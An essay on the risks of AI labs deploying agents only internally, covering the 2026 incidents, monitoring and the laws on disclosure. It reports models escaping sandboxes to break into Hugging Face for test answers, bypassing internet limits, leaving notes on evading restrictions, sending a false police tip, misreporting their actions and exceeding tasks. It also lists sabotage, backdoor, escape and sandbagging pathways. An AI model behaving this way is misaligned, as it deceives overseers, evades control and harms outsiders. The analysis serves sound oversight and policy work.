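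Refusals alone let through about one forbidden request in 12, though OpenAI also has filters and monitoring. Keeping a model inside the lab is still the surest protection against misuse by the public, because outsiders can't use it at all. But this also stops honest people from using the model to repair their own software, a problem that Project Glasswing reduced by giving some of them access.

### Careless developers

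A lab may also want to avoid speeding up developers that take fewer precautions, which is Anthropic's main reason for limiting Fable's help with AI development. Suppose such a developer needs 18 months to build a model that is dangerously good at hacking. An agent that makes the developer's research 1.5 times as fast would cut this to 12 months, giving defenders six months less to prepare. Withholding the agent achieves less if the developer can buy one nearly as good elsewhere.

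Keeping an agent inside the lab also does nothing to slow that lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pacing within a company as choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field as setting up ways to prevent a race to the lowest standard. A lab that refuses to sell an agent but uses it for all its own research is doing neither. It may speed up for a while, because it can give its researchers the processors that would have served customers.

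### More access and fewer safeguards

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on this policy, explains that the risk rises during internal deployment because employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure.

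An agent with access to a lab's code and training systems can affect more people than one with access to a single customer's files, because it can damage the next model, which millions of people may later use.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before any partner did. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they used it widely for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model couldn't manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic assessed. Anthropic left the risks of external use out of the assessment because so few outsiders had the model. Withholding the model kept those risks small but didn't remove any of the risks that Anthropic did assess.

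Models used inside a lab may also run without the safeguards it puts on the models it sells. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed security incidents that had occurred during evaluations of three Claude models, one of them an internal research model. The models had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic usually adds to generally available models to prevent misuse.

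The strongest evidence on this point comes from OpenAI, which announced in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* identifies them as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

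OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it. If so, customers had a safer version of Sol than the one OpenAI was testing. A lab has good reason to test a model without its filters, since it needs to know what the model can do. But then only the test environment contains the model, and in this case the environment failed to do so.

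OpenAI's monitoring had gaps too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training reinforces behavior that scores well.) Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to know that its agents had built a message board and worked together on the attack.

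Closer monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. At that rate, monitoring the model activity of a researcher who uses $600 of inference a day would cost another $120 a day. A lab in a hurry has an incentive to monitor less, and customers can't complain about a weakness in a system they don't use.

Employees can also misuse an agent kept inside the lab. A lab has far fewer employees than customers, but some employees can use a version that complies with any request. Transformer warns that a malicious insider could give a model's weights to a foreign government or direct an unfiltered model to carry out a large cyberattack. Outsiders could also steal the weights and use the model without its filters, which run on the lab's servers.

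Finally, a model kept inside the lab may get less outside testing. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a third organisation tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. A lab that doesn't plan to release a model has less reason to arrange such testing.

OpenAI began to change this in November 2026, when it agreed to give four organisations access to some of its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's tasks include finding out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it.

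WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Access to Slack could matter because employees often discuss an agent's odd behaviour there before anyone writes a report. OpenAI expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

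### How an agent could harm the next model

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview covers six ways an agent could do serious damage from inside a lab. For each one, Anthropic considers how likely the model is to attempt it and how likely the attempt is to succeed.

| Pathway | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Deliberately do slightly poor work across much of the lab's safety research |
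| Targeted undermining | Spoil particular safety projects |
| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses in code that a later model could exploit |
| Poisoned training data | Alter the data that will shape later models |
| Escape | Copy itself to computers outside the lab and keep running there |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running on the lab's own computers without permission |

None of these requires a customer. The fourth is the easiest to imagine, because Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview to generate data. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 practice tasks for the next model, each with a program to score the answers, and 1% of those programs give full marks for cheating. The next model would then train on 1,000 tasks that reward cheating.

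This could happen by accident, although Anthropic's assessment considers only actions that the model should know are wrong. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws of this kind. It found many before Mythos Preview's training began, but it missed some, and the model trained on them.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered the model its best-aligned so far, meaning the closest to behaving as intended, but the risk had risen because the model was much more capable and staff let it do more by itself. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors were dangerous with this model, but warned that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

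This conclusion is reasonable, though Anthropic was assessing its own model and redacted some of the evidence. It also shows why the standard for "aligned enough to use inside" rises as agents do more unsupervised work. If an agent is half as likely to misbehave per task as the last one but does four times as much unsupervised work, the lab should expect twice as many incidents.

### Two scenarios from *AI Behind Closed Doors*

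Stix and colleagues describe two ways in which internal deployment could lead to disaster.

The first risk is losing control of AI through automated research. A lab could train a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, and not notice because the system behaves well in tests. The lab then gives it AI research to do, perhaps including the work of the safety researchers who might have caught it. As the system does more of the research, it gets more computing power and access, which it can use for its own goals. It may also be able to shape its successors.

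The risk comes from using the agent to build new models, so a lab could face it even if it sold the same agent to everyone. Keeping the agent inside the lab increases the risk mainly because fewer people might notice something wrong.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of this scenario. Agents repeatedly broke rules and got past restrictions, but nearly always to finish a task somebody had given them. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview had dangerous goals of its own. The closest case to scheming comes from a Reuters report, cited by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's restrictions. According to Transformer, sabotage is more likely to come from a model trying too hard to follow its instructions than from one with the goal of destroying humanity. Such a model can also do a lot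 of damage, but it will probably be easier to catch, since it has no reason to behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity.

In the second scenario, power becomes concentrated without anyone outside the lab noticing. Automated research makes the lab's models improve faster and faster, and the lab uses the best ones only internally. This gives the company, or a few people who control it, economic and political power. Governments can't respond to abilities they don't know about, and democratic institutions may then weaken gradually or suddenly.

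Unlike the first scenario, this one depends on keeping the agents inside. Selling them would give other people the same abilities and show governments what the models can do. The hidden advantage seems fairly small now, because labs have recently released most models within about three months and Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. If research sped up much more, the advantage would grow even with the same delay. At ten times the old speed, a three-month delay would hide as much progress as labs used to make in two and a half years.

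Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection in case one fails. A lab would test its systems for scheming before using them internally and give staff different levels of access according to need. A board and a team would oversee internal use, and the lab would make emergency plans with the government. Stix and colleagues compare AI with fields such as research on dangerous biological agents, where rules apply to work inside the laboratory as well as to products a company sells.

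OpenAI now does some of this. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI introduced the test for Astra and similar models about a year after Stix and colleagues recommended something like it. OpenAI tightened its other safeguards only after a serious accident.

### The accidents of 2026

OpenAI's first publicly known problem of this kind involved a model that could work on a task for days without help. OpenAI gave employees limited access to the model and monitored them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model did things earlier tests had not predicted. For example, it was told to post an experiment's results only in Slack, but it got past restrictions and posted them on a public website.

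OpenAI had kept the agent internal, but other researchers saw the agent's post before OpenAI took it down, and they used the new training technique that the agent had discovered and described there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of the later entries that built on the technique, while Prime Intellect was testing that model.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on its failures and improved its training. It also added a monitor that checks whole series of actions, since steps that look harmless individually can have a harmful result. When OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again.

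OpenAI argues from this that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so a lab should start with limited, monitored use. This is a good argument for using a model inside the lab before selling it, but it doesn't show that keeping it there permanently is safer. Customers will find faults that employees miss, and outsiders heard about this problem late. Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed it at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics.

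On 20 July, the day of that disclosure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It announced the Hugging Face break-in the next day. It restored the system with much tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, but OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

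On 20 September another OpenAI research model, still in training, got limited access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the run was safe, had relied on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring did detect the access, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

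OpenAI later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IT之家 reports that training stopped for 11 days. OpenAI abandoned training the model involved, even though that training already penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This will help once someone gives the order, but it won't resolve doubts about whether a run should stop, which were part of the problem in September.

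Anthropic had similar problems. On 9 October it reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). For example, Claude had submitted forms it should not have and got around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Some of the actions happened during tests, and at least one happened while a researcher was using a model for work, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

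One of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic was already selling. During an internal test on 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. Keeping the strongest models inside the lab would have made no difference, because Haiku was not one of them.

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* contrasts two common views of these accidents. Many AI safety researchers attribute them to a failure of alignment that they expect to get worse as agents become better at hiding their reasoning, while many security experts blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took something like the second view when he told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent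 monitoring".

The essay argues that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that controlling more capable agents will need new research. This seems right for 2026, and it means a lab could have used the same agents much more safely without withholding or releasing anything. But California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

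### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to research environments with stricter security because early evidence suggested it might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. The effect on computing power is one of the few publicly measured results of a lab restricting only its strongest model.

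The data cover reinforcement learning experiments. The number of processors assigned to Astra-class models had already fallen during the July pause, and it fell a further 59.2% in the week after 7 August. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concluded from these figures that total use had hardly changed.

The same figures also show roughly how large each group was. If *A* is what Astra-class models had before the new restriction and *O* is what all other models had:

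0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *O* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models therefore went from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

The restriction probably made Astra safer to work with, because the experiments that continued had to run under better security. But it didn't slow this kind of research much overall. OpenAI says researchers found other uses for the processors, and argues that any discussion of slowing AI down should cover what happens to computing power that a lab can no longer use as planned.

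Moving to a weaker model isn't always safer, either. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing them. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards on OpenAI's products, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI does not name the models that replaced Astra on its processors, but if Sol was among them, some research moved from a more capable model to one more likely to break the rules.

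The same pattern appears at Anthropic. Help Net Security reports on a test in which Claude works in a deliberately weakened sandbox and can solve most of the tasks only by going outside it. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. If Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.2 for internal use, its partners would have gone on using Mythos 5.1, which went outside the sandbox about seven times as often in this test.

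These results may make the newer models look better than they are. Mythos 5.2 suspected that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, except its twin Fable 5.2. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work. A weaker model also does less damage when it breaks a rule. Still, Sol was capable enough to help break into another company, and OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning with tools on all models at Sol's level or above.

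Limiting only the strongest model can protect against dangers that only that model poses, such as very advanced hacking. But it is a poor way to slow AI research or prevent ordinary misbehaviour, because the lab will use the same processors to run the next-strongest model. A limit on total computing power, or safeguards on several classes of model, would be harder to get round this way.

The data cover only one week and one kind of experiment, when researchers could expect to get Astra back. During a longer restriction, they might run out of useful experiments to do with weaker models, or they might get better at working without Astra.

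### Was GPT-6.1 Astra still fit for internal use?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first.

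Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects, and that the bar is particularly high for models OpenAI releases to users. This suggests that a model can miss the bar for release and still be good enough for staff to use.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers kept using GPT-6.1 Astra. They probably couldn't use it with tools for the first few days, because the September pause was still in force. After that, OpenAI's rules would have allowed internal use if the model had passed the separate safety review for that stage. The rules would also have required OpenAI to monitor any use with tools.

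Labs have kept such models in use internally before. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely while the public had no access to it, and OpenAI restored employees' access to its long-running model after fixing some of its faults. But the main worry about Mythos Preview was that criminals would misuse it. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its own behaviour, which limiting access to OpenAI employees would not fix.

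OpenAI could reasonably argue that its staff are better prepared for these faults than customers are, because they know what to look for and can stop a session quickly. They also need to study a misbehaving model to learn how to train a better one. A customer who asks Codex to tidy a folder may not realize that it has done more than that.

But these faults matter more in AI research. If an agent misreports what it did to a customer's spreadsheet, the damage is usually limited to that customer, but if it misreports an experiment, researchers may train the next model in the wrong way. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic also work with less human review than they used to, so a false report is more likely to go unnoticed.

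A lab can therefore reasonably keep a model like this to study its faults in a sealed environment. Using it to build the next model is much harder to justify, and the standard for that work should probably be at least as high as the standard for release. Researchers lose a useful tool when a lab takes an agent away from them. An OpenAI employee known as Roon, quoted by Transformer, took it as a good sign that the company had accepted this loss when it withdrew its long-running model.

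### Which risks fall and which rise

Whether withholding makes an agent safer depends on where the danger comes from.

| Risk | Effect of keeping the agent inside | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the agent | Falls a lot | They would have to steal it or find an equally good one |
| Careless developers speed up their research | Falls somewhat | They can often buy another lab's agent |
| Employees misuse it | About the same | They have access either way, sometimes without filters |
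| It attacks other systems during training or tests | About the same | This can happen before the lab decides whether to sell |
| It passes faults on to the next model | About the same, or higher | The lab still uses it for research, but fewer people test it |
| A company gains power unnoticed | Rises | Outsiders can't see or use what it has |

For a model with an unusually dangerous skill, such as Mythos Preview in April 2026, the benefit in the first row probably outweighs the other rows for a few weeks or months. The lab can use this time to help defenders and build safeguards. The benefit shrinks as other developers catch up, and the risks in the last two rows grow the longer the lab uses the model in secret.

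A lab that withholds a model for safety should also restrict its own use of it. OpenAI did both with Astra in August, delaying its release and moving it to more secure environments. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but let its own staff use the model widely, including to train other models. Allowing that use was defensible if Anthropic was right that criminals were the main danger, but Anthropic had already assessed the risk from the model's behaviour as higher than before.

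## What must labs tell outsiders about the agents they keep?

Labs have to tell outsiders fairly little about an agent that only their own staff use, and most of what they must report is confidential. California and New York adopted laws in 2025 that require labs to send the state a summary of the worst risks of internal use every three months. The European Union's AI Act probably covers many internal agents too, but it requires the most detail when a model goes on the market. Most of what the public knows about agents inside labs comes from voluntary reports by the labs or from outsiders they let in.

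### Why a sale brings more scrutiny

Product laws usually start to apply when a product reaches the market, and Kwon and Casper think AI laws have followed this model. Lawmakers assumed that a company finishes developing a system before anyone relies on it, and that the harm comes from customers' use. Neither assumption holds for an agent that helps train its successor.

Selling an agent also lets outsiders examine it. Customers complain, researchers run tests and journalists write about the results. AI researchers found the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release, which they could not have done if only Anthropic's staff had used the model.

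In some other industries, the government gets information earlier. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have on-site inspectors who can see real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies submit plans and results to the regulator before and during trials. Drug trials are the closer comparison because a drug company also has to show officials an unfinished product while keeping its methods from competitors.

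### What the laws ask about a staff-only agent

Suppose a lab puts a harness around its newest model and never sells the resulting agent, but gives it to 300 researchers, who use it to design experiments and write training code.

**The EU AI Act** applies to AI systems that companies place on the market and to systems "put into service" for a company's "own use". Kwon and Casper read this as suggesting that the Act covers internal deployment. A general-purpose model comes under the Act once a company builds it into a system, and putting a harness around the model seems to do that.

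The lab's best chance of avoiding the EU AI Act's requirements is Article 2(6), which exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. An agent that only ran experiments might qualify. The exemption would be harder to claim for the agents at Anthropic and OpenAI, because they also repair services that customers use and write product code. It is also debatable whether work on a commercial model counts as scientific research.

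A code of practice published in July 2025 spells out what the Act requires from signatories that make general-purpose models. Under Measure 7.1, a lab's report on a model must describe how people use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". That is close to what an outsider would want to know about the 300 researchers' agent. But the lab doesn't owe the report until it places the model on the market. Before then, the main document is a general framework for how the lab manages risk. Labs must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so European officials might first learn of an internal agent from a report of an incident it caused.

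**California's SB 53** mentions internal use. A lab that keeps an agent for itself would have to assess and manage the risk that the agent causes a catastrophe, including through "loss of human control", and send the state a confidential summary of its assessment every quarter. The summary does not have to include the underlying test results. The lab would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

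Some of these duties depend on whether the lab uses a model "extensively", which the law does not define. Use by the 300 researchers in the example would surely count. Use by ten researchers who each run 100 agents around the clock is a less clear case, because few people are involved but the agents do a great deal of work.

A lab that reports quarterly could also finish a model just after sending one summary and start selling it before the next one is due. Anthropic released its Model 3 between 6 and 14 weeks after training it.

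**New York's RAISE Act**, which the governor signed in December 2025, has nearly the same rules on internal use as California's law and also leaves "extensively" undefined. It gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register with the state, so officials at least know which companies to ask. But it applies only in New York, and it lacks California's protection for certain employees who report dangers. That protection matters more for an internal agent than for a product, because employees may be the only people who see what the agent does.

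A short reporting deadline does not help if the lab hasn't noticed the incident, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice Claude's false tip to the police.

Labs also write their own compliance documents. Anthropic has a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a lab can satisfy the law with a weaker document than the one it shows the public. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of Anthropic at length and pointed out that the company had supported SB 53.

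### What regulators still can't see

Kwon and Casper compared these three sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, with a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found the same three kinds of gap in all of them.

One gap is uncertainty about what the rules cover, such as the meaning of "extensively" and the scope of the research exemption. The federal bill has the widest gap of this kind, because the government could enforce it only when a company released a system externally. That limit fits badly with the bill's aim of having evaluators look for "scheming behavior" and loss of control, which Kwon and Casper consider most likely where agents have wide permissions and few safeguards, as they often do inside labs.

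It is also less clear when a regulator should review an internal agent. Each new version of a product gives the regulator a natural time to look again, while an internal agent can change every day. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, but the lab decides what is material.

An agent can also become more dangerous without any change to its model. If a lab lets its research agent launch training runs, the agent can do much more damage with the same weights. Rules that cover only new models would miss this, so they should also cover giving an existing agent access to new systems.

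The hardest gap to close is that regulators can't ask about a system they don't know exists, and often only the lab can tell them about it. The federal bill would let officials demand code, data and even model weights, but they would first have to work out which company to investigate. New York's register lists companies but not their internal systems, and neither state has an independent way to check what a lab reports. Better definitions would fix much of the first gap, but closing this one would require someone who has access to the lab and doesn't answer to it.

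### What labs could disclose

The laws also don't specify what a useful report on an internal agent should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes an answer. Its proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the lab also sells that model. This is better than covering only models restricted to staff, which would let a lab stop reporting on its research agent by selling a version of it.

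Their list covers abilities, use, safety measures and governance. For governance, a lab would disclose which uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour. The other three are harder to disclose without revealing something the lab wants to keep secret.

| Topic | Examples of what a lab would disclose | What this could give away | How to limit the harm |
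|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Scores on AI research tests; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Research strategy, or a new model before its launch | Publish late, or as relative figures |
| Use | Types of task; how long agents run unsteered; share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | Where in training the lab uses agents | Publish a summary and give auditors the details |
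| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Weaknesses that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit | Share the details only with regulators and trusted outsiders |

Charnock and colleagues accept that the public will know less than regulators and auditors. Kwon and Casper focus mainly on what regulators can find out, and their example of the nuclear inspector implies a similar arrangement, since an inspector sees much that never becomes public. Both approaches protect trade secrets from competitors more than from the state.

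The computing figure in the table would be especially useful for showing whether labs are starting to keep their agents. If a lab moved most of its processors from customers to its own researchers, outsiders would see the change even if the lab announced nothing. Charnock and colleagues worry that competitors would see it too and feel they had to do the same, so they would let a lab give such a figure to regulators in confidence if publishing it might speed up a race.

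They also suggest that labs report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This rule would cover models that may never go on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Labs already publish some items on the list. OpenAI has described which research tasks its agents do, how many run at once and how often people must step in. It did not give the share of changes to its training code that a human expert reviews. That may be the most valuable figure on the list, because people at both OpenAI and Anthropic now review less of what agents write.

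Outside access can improve safety even when the public learns few details. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Publishing exactly how the attacks worked would mostly have helped other attackers.

But a lab's summary of itself can mislead without containing anything false. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding this about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

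An expert reader can catch some of the problems. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could do all of it. Anthropic's later figures suggest that this happened.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of letting outsiders see more than the public does. Anthropic had already shared an unredacted version of its own report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In the autumn, METR collected evidence itself, and Anthropic then decided how much of it METR could publish.

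uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, includes the terms. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing, and it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing which parts it could and couldn't discuss.

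Readers therefore know that METR found no serious bottleneck to faster progress but can't see its analysis of the bottlenecks. According to KSL, the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Removing the evidence was a greater loss because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. A trusted assessor's summary would have been nearly as good as the data if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but when the experts who have seen the data are unsure, it would help to have others look at it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

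In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish said that explaining what is driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which "would make the risks METR is worried about worse". McCandlish thought Anthropic had decided correctly, but added that it was still weighing the pros and cons.

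This is a good defence of hiding methods, which other labs could copy, but a weaker one for hiding measurements. A chart that shows how fast something improved, but not why, gives competitors much less to copy. Outsiders can't judge how much of the removed evidence was methods and how much was measurements, because that is hidden too.

In reply, thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but considered the report worth having despite them. He suggests that Congress read the full version, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena documents from Anthropic. This addresses McCandlish's main point, since members of Congress could read the evidence without Anthropic publishing it for competitors, though the risk of a leak would grow with the number of readers.

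Anthropic can also get a second opinion without Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports but had not asked for one. The same article describes an incident that Anthropic redacted from its August report. Claude had read the unredacted account, judged the incident important and concluded that Anthropic could publish it in some form. This suggests that Anthropic could have published something short of the full account, though Claude's opinion does not settle what is safe to publish.

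### Publishing the speed but not the recipe

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). It plans to keep publishing figures on its progress even if no law requires it, while protecting security and proprietary information.

The idea is that people can't have an informed view on automated research unless they know how fast the systems inside labs are developing, as well as hearing about safeguards and accidents. METR made a related proposal in October, with broad questions about acceleration that it thinks the public needs to understand.

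A requirement like this could avoid part of McCandlish's objection, because a lab would report how fast its research was moving without explaining why. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, so at least one lab already accepts that such a number can be public.

It is hard to choose which measures labs should report. OpenAI's own figures mostly measure how much its researchers use agents, and it admits that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those figures. If each lab picked its own measure, it could choose a flattering one, and nobody could compare labs. A law would have to name the measures or appoint somebody to do so, and the measures would probably have to change often. For example, coding-agent use was informative at the start of 2026, when OpenAI's median researcher used agents only modestly, but it will be much less informative once everyone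 uses them all day.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic wants binding rules as well. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. Developers would issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The rules would apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

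The spending test matters for internal agents because a lab that kept everything it built would have no AI revenue. A test based on revenue alone would exempt that lab, even though outsiders would know least about it.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further and set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them:

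- **Risk assessments.** A lab would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when it released one.
- **Tests and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would get access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
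- **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing.** An agency could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose specific levels.

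Under the laws described above, a lab assesses the risk of its own agent and decides for itself whether staff may use it. The biggest change under Amodei's plan would be that a regulator could block staff from using the agent, even before any customer has access to it.

Anthropic has started a shorter version of the wait. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company will not use a new model for research on the next one's capabilities until 14 days after training. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Diario TI reports that he calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

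The wait would probably have a modest effect at first, because researchers would keep using the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. The wait would matter more if AI could build its own successors quickly. Even if training were instant, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of much stronger models a year and a 60-day wait about six, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day wait.

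A long wait could also reverse the release gap, so that a lab sells a model before its own researchers can use it to build the next one. Sixty to 90 days is about 9 to 13 weeks, which may be longer than Anthropic took to release Model 3. If the law bound only the lab that made the model, a competitor could buy the model and use it sooner than its maker. To work, the rule would also have to cover customers that build frontier models.

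A lab could avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none of which produced a "much more capable" model. If the wait began only when training ended, the lab could also let researchers use an early version while training continued. An outsider would need to see the lab's internal records to notice either.

Embedded evaluators are the most important of the five principles because the others are hard to enforce without them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules. They could also read what the company won't publish, so a lab could keep its methods private without asking the public to take its word.

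In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, largely to protect the labs' intellectual property. OpenAI's outside assessors, for instance, can't read the company's Slack. The need to protect trade secrets, which keeps evidence out of public reports, therefore also limits the evaluators who were supposed to make up for that missing evidence.

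### Objections from opposite sides

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit itself at others' expense. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

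*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports a similar but more detailed argument from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil. Le Pogam argues that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow would let the leading labs write them and shut others out. Le Pogam adds that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

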